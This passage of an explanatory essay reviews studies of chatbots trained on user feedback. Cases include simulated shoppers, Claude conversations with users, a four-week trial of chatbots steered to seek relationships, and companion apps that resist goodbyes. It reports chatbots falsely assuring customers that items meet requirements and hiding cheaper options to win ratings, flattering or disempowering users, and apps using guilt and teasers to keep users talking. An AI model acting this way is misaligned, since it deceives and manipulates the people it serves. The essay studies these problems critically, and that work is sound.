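Suppose she needs 8K resolution. The listing for the cheapest set doesn't mention resolution, and 30% of sets like it are 8K. A suitable set is worth +1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving without a set 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, she sees that buying is a bad bet and leaves. If it assures her that the set is 8K, she becomes 95% sure and buys. Then

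$$\text{her forecast: } 0.95(1)+0.05(-1)=0.9, \qquad \text{her real prospects: } 0.3(1)+0.7(-1)=-0.4.$$

Ratings based on her forecast reward the false assurance, because 0.9 is higher than the 0 she expects from leaving. On average, ratings given after the set arrives will reward the honest answer instead.

Liang and colleagues state this more generally. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the chat, $s$ the state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit she can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on $z$. The two values are

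$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}[U(s,z)].$$

In the first, $s$ comes from $b(z)$, her beliefs after the chat, so the chatbot can raise the value by making her more hopeful. In the second, $s$ comes from $p$, a source that has no access to what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can raise the value only by leading her to decisions that work out better.

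The researchers simulate the outcome, because letting real people suffer the results of bad advice would be slow and hard to justify. A language model predicts what would follow from the user's decision, and the evaluator sees this prediction before rating the conversation. The simulator will sometimes be wrong, but if its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, the chatbot can't earn a better rating by misleading the user about the outcome.

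### Simulated customers

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each task had ten categories, such as televisions or laptops, and the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had the full list of features, and the customer had to ask about them. Two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbot. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes and gave the feedback.

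For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons. In each, a simulated customer consulted two stores' chatbots and said which store's service was more satisfactory. With immediate feedback, the customer answered as soon as the conversations ended. With "partial hindsight", the customer first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement.

The researchers then scored how well customers had actually done:

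- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for buying an item that failed to meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer needed an 8K television. Two sets qualified, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the first would score 1 and buying the second 0.77. The third set cost $1,010, and its listing didn't state its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said it was 8K too, and the customer bought it.

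As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. In PPO, the chatbot keeps writing new replies for a reward model to score, while in DPO it learns directly from the stored comparisons.

| Training method | Feedback | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
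| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that customers would, on average, have been better off leaving without buying anything. Only unsuitable purchases score below 0, and none scores below −1, so at least 71% of these customers bought something that did not meet their one requirement. Yet their satisfaction works out to about 4.9 on a five-point scale. A developer who compared the chatbots by satisfaction alone would choose the one that misled most of its customers.

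The damage was greater with PPO, as expected from over-optimization, because a chatbot that writes new replies can keep finding ones the reward model overrates. Hindsight made utility positive, but 0.18 is still modest, since a perfect purchase earns 1.

The simulator did not need to be very accurate. When the researchers used Llama-2-7B as the simulator instead of the large model, utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This supports their claim that the simulator's independence from the chatbot's words matters more than its accuracy, at least in a task this simple.

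Training on immediate feedback about shopping also seems to have made Llama-3-8B more likely to make things up on other topics. On a test of recognising false answers to general questions, it scored 57% before any of this training, 50% after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after training with hindsight.

### Two ratings from the same person

Simulated customers may not react as people do, so the researchers also recruited 200 participants online. Each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, half with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained with partial hindsight. They asked about features and prices, received answers the chatbot had generated in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return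 it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same first ratings, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. Participants' first ratings correlated with their utility when they used the hindsight-trained chatbot, with no detectable correlation when they used the other one. A rating given at the end of a conversation can therefore be a fair guide to the quality of advice until a developer trains on it. A developer who tested such ratings only on conversations with an honest chatbot would have found that they worked.

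Returning an item is a later choice, so these results also help show whether ratings predict people's choices. The first ratings did not predict that one chatbot's customers would return items nearly three times as often. The second ratings put the chatbots in the right order, but participants gave them just before deciding whether to return the item, with the same new fact in mind. Nobody asked participants whether they would use the chatbot again, the choice companies usually count.

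The differences between the chatbots are too large to be explained by chance variation among the participants. But ten scenarios are a small sample of the advice people ask for, and participants spent about five minutes on the task without risking their own money.

### What a later judgement gains and loses

The students in the cold-water experiment also judged after the event, but they chose which trial to repeat from memory alone, having learned nothing new about the trials since feeling the pain. The shoppers had little time to forget anything between their two ratings, but in that time they learned the most important fact, which was how the advice had turned out.

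Waiting therefore doesn't by itself make a judgement better or worse. A later judgement can improve on an earlier one when it uses information the earlier one lacked. The peak-end problem arises when people forget information they once had.

Hindsight ratings from real users will often reflect both knowledge of the outcome and fading memory of the session. Suppose someone spends two irritating hours on a job application with a chatbot and gets the job three weeks later. Her hindsight rating can reflect the job, unlike the rating she gave when the session ended, but it may leave out most of the irritation. Under the welfare-tracking criterion, the developer should therefore keep the ratings from the session and add reports from the following weeks, rather than replace them all with a single later rating. Showing the user her old conversation before she rates it in hindsight would be easier,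 but it would remind her what the chatbot said and probably not how tedious the wait was.

The shopping results don't support momentary ratings, because the utility score measures met requirements and price, not how buyers felt. A buyer who never notices that her television isn't 8K might enjoy it for years, but her purchase would still score −1. Ratings taken during the chat would also have missed the problem, as in the traveller's case.

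### Simulated judges, omissions and luck

Because Llama-3.1-70B supplied all the training feedback, the researchers checked its judgement against people's. Thirty people judged each of ten scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same store as the model. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that agreed with the majority only 70% of the time would still have about a 3% chance of matching it in all ten.

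Partial hindsight also leaves room for misleading omissions, because the evaluator learns how the chosen option turned out but nothing about a better one that the chatbot hid. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, and checking the purchase would only have confirmed that the racks were adjustable. The researchers also tried "oracle hindsight", which reveals everything about the options. That is possible in a shop with three products, but people making real decisions rarely have a complete list of alternatives.

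Many outcomes are also much harder to simulate than a purchase. A model can check a television against a table of features, but it has far less information when a user asks whether to leave her husband. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with several stages will need more elaborate simulations. If the simulator makes the same factual errors as the chatbot, ratings based on simulated outcomes will confirm those errors, even though the chatbot has no incentive to exaggerate them.

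Another objection is that good advice sometimes turns out badly, and people who know the outcome may blame the adviser for bad luck. In many cases this would only add noise. Suppose one chatbot's advice works 90% of the time and another's works 60% of the time, and users prefer whichever advice worked. Users would then prefer the better chatbot in 36% of comparisons and the worse one in 6%, and the rest would be ties. Over 10,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to favour the better advice.

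Rare disasters are a more serious problem for ratings made after the outcome is known. Suppose one investment gains $100 in 99% of cases and loses $20,000 in the rest, for an average loss of $101, while another always gains $20. Users who compare results would prefer the first 99% of the time. Their comparisons record which result was better but not by how much, so a reward model trained on them would strongly favour the first investment. A simulator could help by generating many outcomes of the same decision and showing the evaluator the whole range, whereas a real user experiences only one. The shopping experiments don't test any of this, because their outcomes followed from facts that the chatbot already had.

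### Asking users again after two days

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose collecting reflections from real users as the results of their decisions become known. Their browser extension, BITE, detects conversations on nine topics, such as shopping, travel and homework, and prompts the user to rate the answer. It then searches the user's Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation. When it finds one, it shows her the original exchange and prompts her to say whether she would now rate it differently.

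Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of these received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

| What participants rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

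Some participants had clearly learned something about how good the advice was. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy as ChatGPT described it, and a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. Others checked the chatbot's suggestions against websites or tried them out.

The results are too weak to show a general pattern. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also say they can't tell better judgement from changed expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it is known. Answering the questions repeatedly may also have had an effect, since one participant said it had made her warier of the chatbot's affirming tone. A useful control would be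 to ask some users for a second rating after the same delay, without waiting for a related email.

Users also get BITE's second question only if a matching email arrives. Someone who received a useless itinerary and gave up on the trip might never get to say so. Two days is a short wait for many kinds of advice. If each day's consequences count 95% as much as the previous day's, about 86% of the total weight falls after the second day and about 20% after the thirtieth. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest possible error from stopping early shrinks at the same rate as this remaining weight. The actual error may be much smaller, because a shopper can find out on the first day that she has the wrong television.

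### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Users may never get the information that would change their minds about some kinds of bad advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They say an exchange disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values.

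A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for these harms. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe cases included confirming a user's delusions and making many of her decisions for her. More than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test with so few levels.

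About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, and the other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. Anthropic says AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

The researchers graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. For each of the three harms, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this held across subjects.

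Some users also told Claude later in the conversation what had happened. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it. The researchers paraphrased their reaction as "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the rated sample, conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values had a much lower thumbs-up rate than average.

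Another group of about 50 users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other false accounts of their lives. Because of these beliefs, some ended relationships or confronted people. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Conversations with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs received above-average ratings.

This difference makes sense if people change their rating only when they learn something. Someone who sends a cold message to her sister soon gets a reply, which she can learn from. Someone who becomes convinced that her neighbours are spying on her may treat whatever happens next as confirmation, so she would probably give another thumbs up if asked again in a month. In the shopping study, the researchers made sure every buyer learned the truth.

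The evidence is limited because it compares ratings from different conversations, not an early and a late rating from the same person. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. The study misses people who regretted a message but never told Claude. It also can't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

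Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would push a policy towards the disempowering replies that users seemed to like. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Choosing from more replies changed the share of disempowering picks little, so this reward model neither strongly favoured such replies nor screened them out. The model that judged which replies were disempowering was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

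The researchers recommend training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users occasionally. They also acknowledge that people may keep wanting to defer to an AI. Under the choice-predictive criterion, a developer has little reason to change anything when someone asks for a script, sends it, is pleased with the result and comes back for another.

Their own standard is accurate belief and fidelity to one's values, which can also conflict with the welfare-tracking criterion. If Claude assures a user that she is a prophet, she may feel wonderful for weeks. For as long as she believed it, her momentary ratings and her answer to a check-in would both be high, so someone would have to examine the claim itself to discover the problem.

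## A four-week trial in which liking and wanting came apart

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed about 2,000 people who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Their trial can show how a person's feelings about a chatbot change as she keeps using it, which neither the shopping study nor the study of Claude can do. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, controlled how strongly the chatbot encouraged friendship. They also collected several kinds of data that a developer might train on, and the developer would reach different conclusions depending on which kind she used.

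### Wanting without liking

People usually want what they like, but they can want something without liking it, or like it without wanting it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) traces this idea to experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes much as babies do. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in certain brain areas stopped seeking food or any other reward, yet they still licked their lips when given a sweet solution. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to enjoy it more.

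Addictive drugs can make this system more reactive for months or years. In vulnerable people, the urge for a drug may therefore grow even if the pleasure stays the same or declines. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that they were getting only a placebo.

Kirk and colleagues borrowed the distinction but did not study the brain. They measured liking by asking people after each session how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly question about whether people felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This measure is rough because people may feel sad simply because they enjoyed the conversations. "Wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense also need not be conscious, so a questionnaire might not detect it.

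### Adjusting how friendly a model is

A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers. Kirk and colleagues altered these numbers in Llama-3.1-70B. At layer 31, they took the list $h$ for each piece of text and added a fixed list $v$, called a steering vector, multiplied by a number $\lambda$:

$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the model seek a relationship with the user, a negative one makes it cold and formal, and zero leaves it unchanged.

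To find $v$, the researchers had language models write nearly 16,000 training examples, each containing a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experience or confided in the user. Let $d$ be either +1 or −1, chosen at random. Write $\Delta_{\text{warm}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cold}}$ for the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities when the model adds $dv$. Training adjusted $v$ to minimise

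$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\,d\,(\Delta_{\text{warm}}-\Delta_{\text{cold}})\big).$$

A vector that changed nothing would have a loss of 0.69. If adding a vector raised the warm reply's log-probability by 10 and lowered the cold reply's by 10, the loss would fall to about 0.13. Because $d$ is sometimes −1, subtracting the vector must also favour the cold reply.

The researchers steered the model instead of instructing it to be friendly because users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, relationship-seeking scores changed by about four points on a ten-point scale for models that relied on instructions, and by less than a quarter of a point for the steered model.

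The vector affected sycophancy as well as friendliness. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at $\lambda=-1.5$ to 89% at $\lambda=1.5$. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but people may still have been responding partly to flattery.

### Four weeks of ratings

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population by age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of five values of $\lambda$ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. Half used a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but this memory made little difference to most results. Each conversation lasted 5 to 10 minutes. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

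The main comparison is between models with a positive $\lambda$ (warm) and models with a negative $\lambda$ (cold). All measures below except the two health scores use a 100-point scale.

| What people reported | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, after each session | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was, after each session | +0.2 (not significant) | No detectable change in the gap |
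| How pleasant their mood was, after each session | +2.5 | The lift from warm models declined |
| Feeling understood, each week | +10.3 | Fell, slightly faster with warm models |
| Sadness that the conversations were over, each week | +6.0 | Rose, slightly faster with warm models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship, at the end | +5.8 | – |
| Emotional and social health, at the end | No detectable difference | – |

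The gap in engagingness between the warm and cold models shrank over the month, but only about half of that was because people tired of the warm models. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the cold models rose by nearly 4. In the twentieth session, people still found the warm models more engaging on average.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) describes the results as an addiction-like pattern in which people seek more companionship while enjoying it less. That fits some participants but seems too strong for the group as a whole. Kirk and colleagues note differences from addiction. For example, stronger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, but people became less attached to the warmest model than to the moderately warm one.

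Sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the models, but mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid task. Losing the paid task may have made some of them sad, but that would not explain why sadness was higher with the warm models, because the researchers assigned people to models at random.

Excitement fades and attachment grows in good friendships too, so these changes would not be worrying by themselves. Kirk and colleagues are concerned because people also felt less understood as the weeks passed. That decline was small, though, and by their estimates people still felt about 9 points more understood by the warm models than by the cold ones in the final week.

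### Goodbyes and future companionship

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, so the choice was a modest behavioural test of attachment. Overall, 44% said goodbye.

The goodbyes are harder to interpret than the questionnaires. They were most common with a moderately warm model, but people also often said goodbye to the coldest model, and the average difference between warm and cold models was not significant. After saying goodbye, about 16% felt more negative towards the coldest model, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Some people may have hoped for a kinder last exchange.

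The odds that someone would say goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. This is consistent with attachment growing with use, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

The effect on how likely people thought they were to seek companionship from AI is clearer. People who had used warm models rated this likelihood 5.8 points higher, after adjustment for their answers before the trial. Emotional conversations raised the rating by 7.5 points compared with political ones. A single session had no detectable effect a month later.

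Kirk and colleagues also looked at how liking and sadness changed for each person:

| | Sadness rose | Sadness fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

About three fifths of participants came to like their chatbot more. Liking and wanting diverged in the worrying direction for the 23% who liked it less but were sadder to stop. The researchers estimate that giving 23 people a warm model instead of a cold one would add one person to this group. They estimate the same increase from giving 11 people a warm model that discussed emotional topics instead of a cold one that discussed politics.

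These categories depend only on whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point is in the same group as someone who came to find the chatbot tiresome. The extra cases are better evidence of a shift in the population than of dependency in any particular person.

### What each criterion would select

This trial gives little direct evidence of what people later choose, which a developer using the choice-predictive criterion needs to know. Participants were paid £12 an hour and had to attend nearly every session, so attendance doesn't show who would have returned freely. Dropout was similar across the models. The closest substitute for data on voluntary return is participants' stated wish for future companionship, which was strongest at $\lambda=0.5$.

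Weekly sadness predicted this wish well. If it also predicted real return visits better than the alternatives, the developer would choose it as her training signal, much as Meta's team chose hearts because they were linked to return visits. Training on sadness would reward a policy for making people sorry to leave, whether or not they had enjoyed the conversation.

The chatbot can also change the choices she is trying to predict. Someone who would not have wanted an AI companion in April may want one in May because they spent the month talking to a warm model. That choice then confirms the signal as a good predictor, even though the policy helped create the demand.

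The result under the welfare-tracking criterion depends on how long the developer collects ratings. In the first session, the warm models led by 11 points in engagingness, which was 1.5 times their average lead over the month and nearly three times their lead in the twentieth session. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would therefore give warmth too much weight relative to other qualities, such as accuracy.

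She would still prefer a warm model if she added up the month's ratings. The warm models' average lead of 7.4 points adds up to about 150 points over 20 sessions, and the best-rated setting was again $\lambda=0.5$. If the gap kept closing at the same rate, the cold models would start to get higher ratings after about 32 sessions and would match the warm models' total after about 62, or roughly three months of weekdays. But such trends often level off, so the cold models might never catch up.

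Developers may already be close to the setting people liked most. Kirk and colleagues had another language model grade 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. The median 2025 model scored about the same as Llama with $\lambda=0.28$.

The sum of these ratings also only approximates total utility. People rated each conversation once, after it had finished, so each rating is a retrospective judgement of 5 to 10 minutes, which a good final reply could have raised. They also rated the chatbot, from "boring" to "engaging", rather than how they felt.

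The mood reports come closer to measuring experienced welfare. People assigned to emotional topics rated how pleasant they felt before and after each conversation. The later rating records only one moment, though, so someone who felt miserable for eight minutes and relieved at the end would appear to have had a good session.

### Pleasant sessions without better health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and contact with other people. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The estimated difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models was zero standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health, it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals make a large benefit or harm within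 a month unlikely.

Pleasant sessions could still have had some benefit. Suppose a warm model improved a user's mood by 2.5 points for an hour after each conversation. With one conversation in a 16-hour waking day, her average mood would rise by only about 0.16 points. The welfare-tracking criterion would count this gain, even though a questionnaire would hardly detect it.

But someone who turns to a chatbot because she is lonely probably wants more than ten pleasant minutes a day. She may want friends for their own sake, and adding up her pleasant moments can't account for that, as Nozick's experience machine shows. A developer who looked only at session ratings would choose the moderately warm model and never learn that it hadn't made people less lonely.

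The warm and cold groups both used a chatbot, so comparing them can't show whether either group did better than it would have without one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness over up to a week. Daily texting with a companion helped less than texting with another person, although the people who texted each other had briefly met first. In a six-week study of college students, a companion designed for wellness improved wellbeing compared with having no app.

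Longer use outside experiments may be worse for wellbeing. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed Character.AI users over time, reports that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This doesn't show that the companions caused the decline, because people whose friendships were already fading may have relied on them more.

The topic of conversation slightly affected emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' trial. People who discussed emotional topics finished the month 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that political conversations helped, rather than that emotional ones did harm. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomise people between the trials.

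### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some apps prolong conversations in ways that seem to have little to do with liking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

They did this 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, such as by protesting that she was leaving too soon or claiming to need her. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, did this.

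The researchers then tested the replies on people. After a 15-minute conversation with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 participants each sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wished them a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Said she had one more thing to tell them | 98 | 3.6 |
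| Pretended to grab their arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complained that they had not answered her | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protested that they were leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Said that she existed only for them | 42 | 0.9 |

Replies that promised one more thing kept people in the conversation about six times as long as an ordinary farewell did. In their summary, the researchers report that such replies increased the number of messages by up to 14 times.

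Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Participants rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, including whether continuing seemed likely to be fun. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, these enjoyment ratings were about 57 out of 100 whether Jessie said a normal goodbye or promised one more thing. Curiosity rose from roughly 51 with the normal goodbye to 68 with the promise. Whether people had already talked to her for 5 or 15 minutes made no detectable difference.

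In the first experiment, anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer. Many seem to have stayed just long enough to object. Guilt explained none of the effects. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of people had repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

The evidence that curiosity kept people longer is weaker than the ratings suggest. The reply kept people more than 80 seconds longer in the first experiment, but curiosity accounted for only about 6 or 7 extra seconds in the second. Most of the effect may come from something the questions did not measure, such as the habit of waiting when someone says she has one more thing to tell you.

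A signal that rewarded extra minutes or messages would favour all five tactics. Asking people whether they would keep using the app would catch some of these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people a farewell exchange and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a 100-point scale, the average likelihood was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the grabbed arm and 70 after the claim to exist only for the user. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, not significantly different from the neutral reply.

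The most effective way to delay people therefore also looked acceptable when judged by whether they intended to leave the app. But these people had only read about a single exchange, and users might lose patience if a companion did this every night. The study also doesn't show where the apps' replies came from. They could have come from training on engagement or from developers' instructions.

### Training on how people's lives go

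Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one optional version of their chatbots optimised for users' long-term well-being. This version would be for personal problems and decisions, while ordinary preference training could continue for tasks such as coding. By well-being they mean how well a person's life goes over time, which can include painful moments. Their example is a woman in labour, who may be in great pain and extremely happy.

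They would ask users days or weeks after a conversation whether they regretted what they had done, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards their goals. Other outcomes include better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate chatbots, and would train on them only after checking that the questions measured what they were meant to.

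This proposal doesn't fit either of the developer's criteria. Regret and clarity are judgements about the past, so faulty memory can distort them, and they may not predict whether someone comes back. A company also can't tell whether a user's beliefs are accurate just by asking her.

It is also hard to tell which replies contributed to a later outcome. Anderson and colleagues imagine a woman who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous messages. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer on any one evening, but repeating it for weeks may keep her from facing the truth. Even then, no single reply looks bad enough to penalise.

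They suggest three ways to train for such outcomes, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or offering sympathy without endorsing everything they say. Researchers would still have to show that these qualities lead to better outcomes.

A more expensive method trains a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. If $\Phi_t$ is its prediction after turn $t$, a simple version rewards each turn by the change in the prediction:

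$$r_t = \Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \Phi_T-\Phi_0.$$

Suppose the predicted chance that the user will gain clarity starts at 0.5, falls to 0.4 after an uncomfortable question and then rises to 0.7. The two turns earn −0.1 and +0.3, for a total of 0.2. Extra turns that leave the final prediction unchanged add nothing to the total. Rewarding each change in the prediction gives the policy more frequent feedback, but someone must still decide which outcome to predict. The policy could also learn to exploit the prediction model's errors, as it can with any learned reward.

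The most expensive method compares whole series of conversations and gives a higher rank to those that led to less regret. This avoids dividing credit among individual replies, but the company has to wait for the outcomes and persuade users to report them. A user's regret may also have more to do with her partner than with the chatbot. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the chatbot would help separate its influence from other causes.

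Kirk and colleagues' trial gives an idea of how much scarcer health data can be than ratings. Over a month of sessions, participants gave 37,556 sets of ratings, but each person could provide only one before-and-after comparison of their health, and about 1,820 people reached the final session. A company has far more users, but the ones who answer a follow-up may be those with something to complain about or celebrate.

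Follow-up questions also require people to share more about their private lives. Anderson and colleagues want voluntary participation and minimal data collection. They accept that measurement will be difficult, but point out that companies already train on signals such as engagement, which can affect users' lives without anyone checking how.

A chatbot trained to improve people's lives might also impose its makers' idea of a good life. To avoid this, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose its role. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges her. When the chatbot disagrees with her, it should briefly explain why, citing her stated goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it or change its role.

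This answers much of the worry well. Someone who chooses a coach in advance has agreed to some discomfort for a reason she understands, unlike the students who chose the longer cold-water trial because they misremembered it. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and they want companies to have these checked too. A user's choice between a coach and a companion may also depend partly on which chatbot she started with. After a month, participants who had used a warm model wanted more AI companionship than those who had used a cold one.
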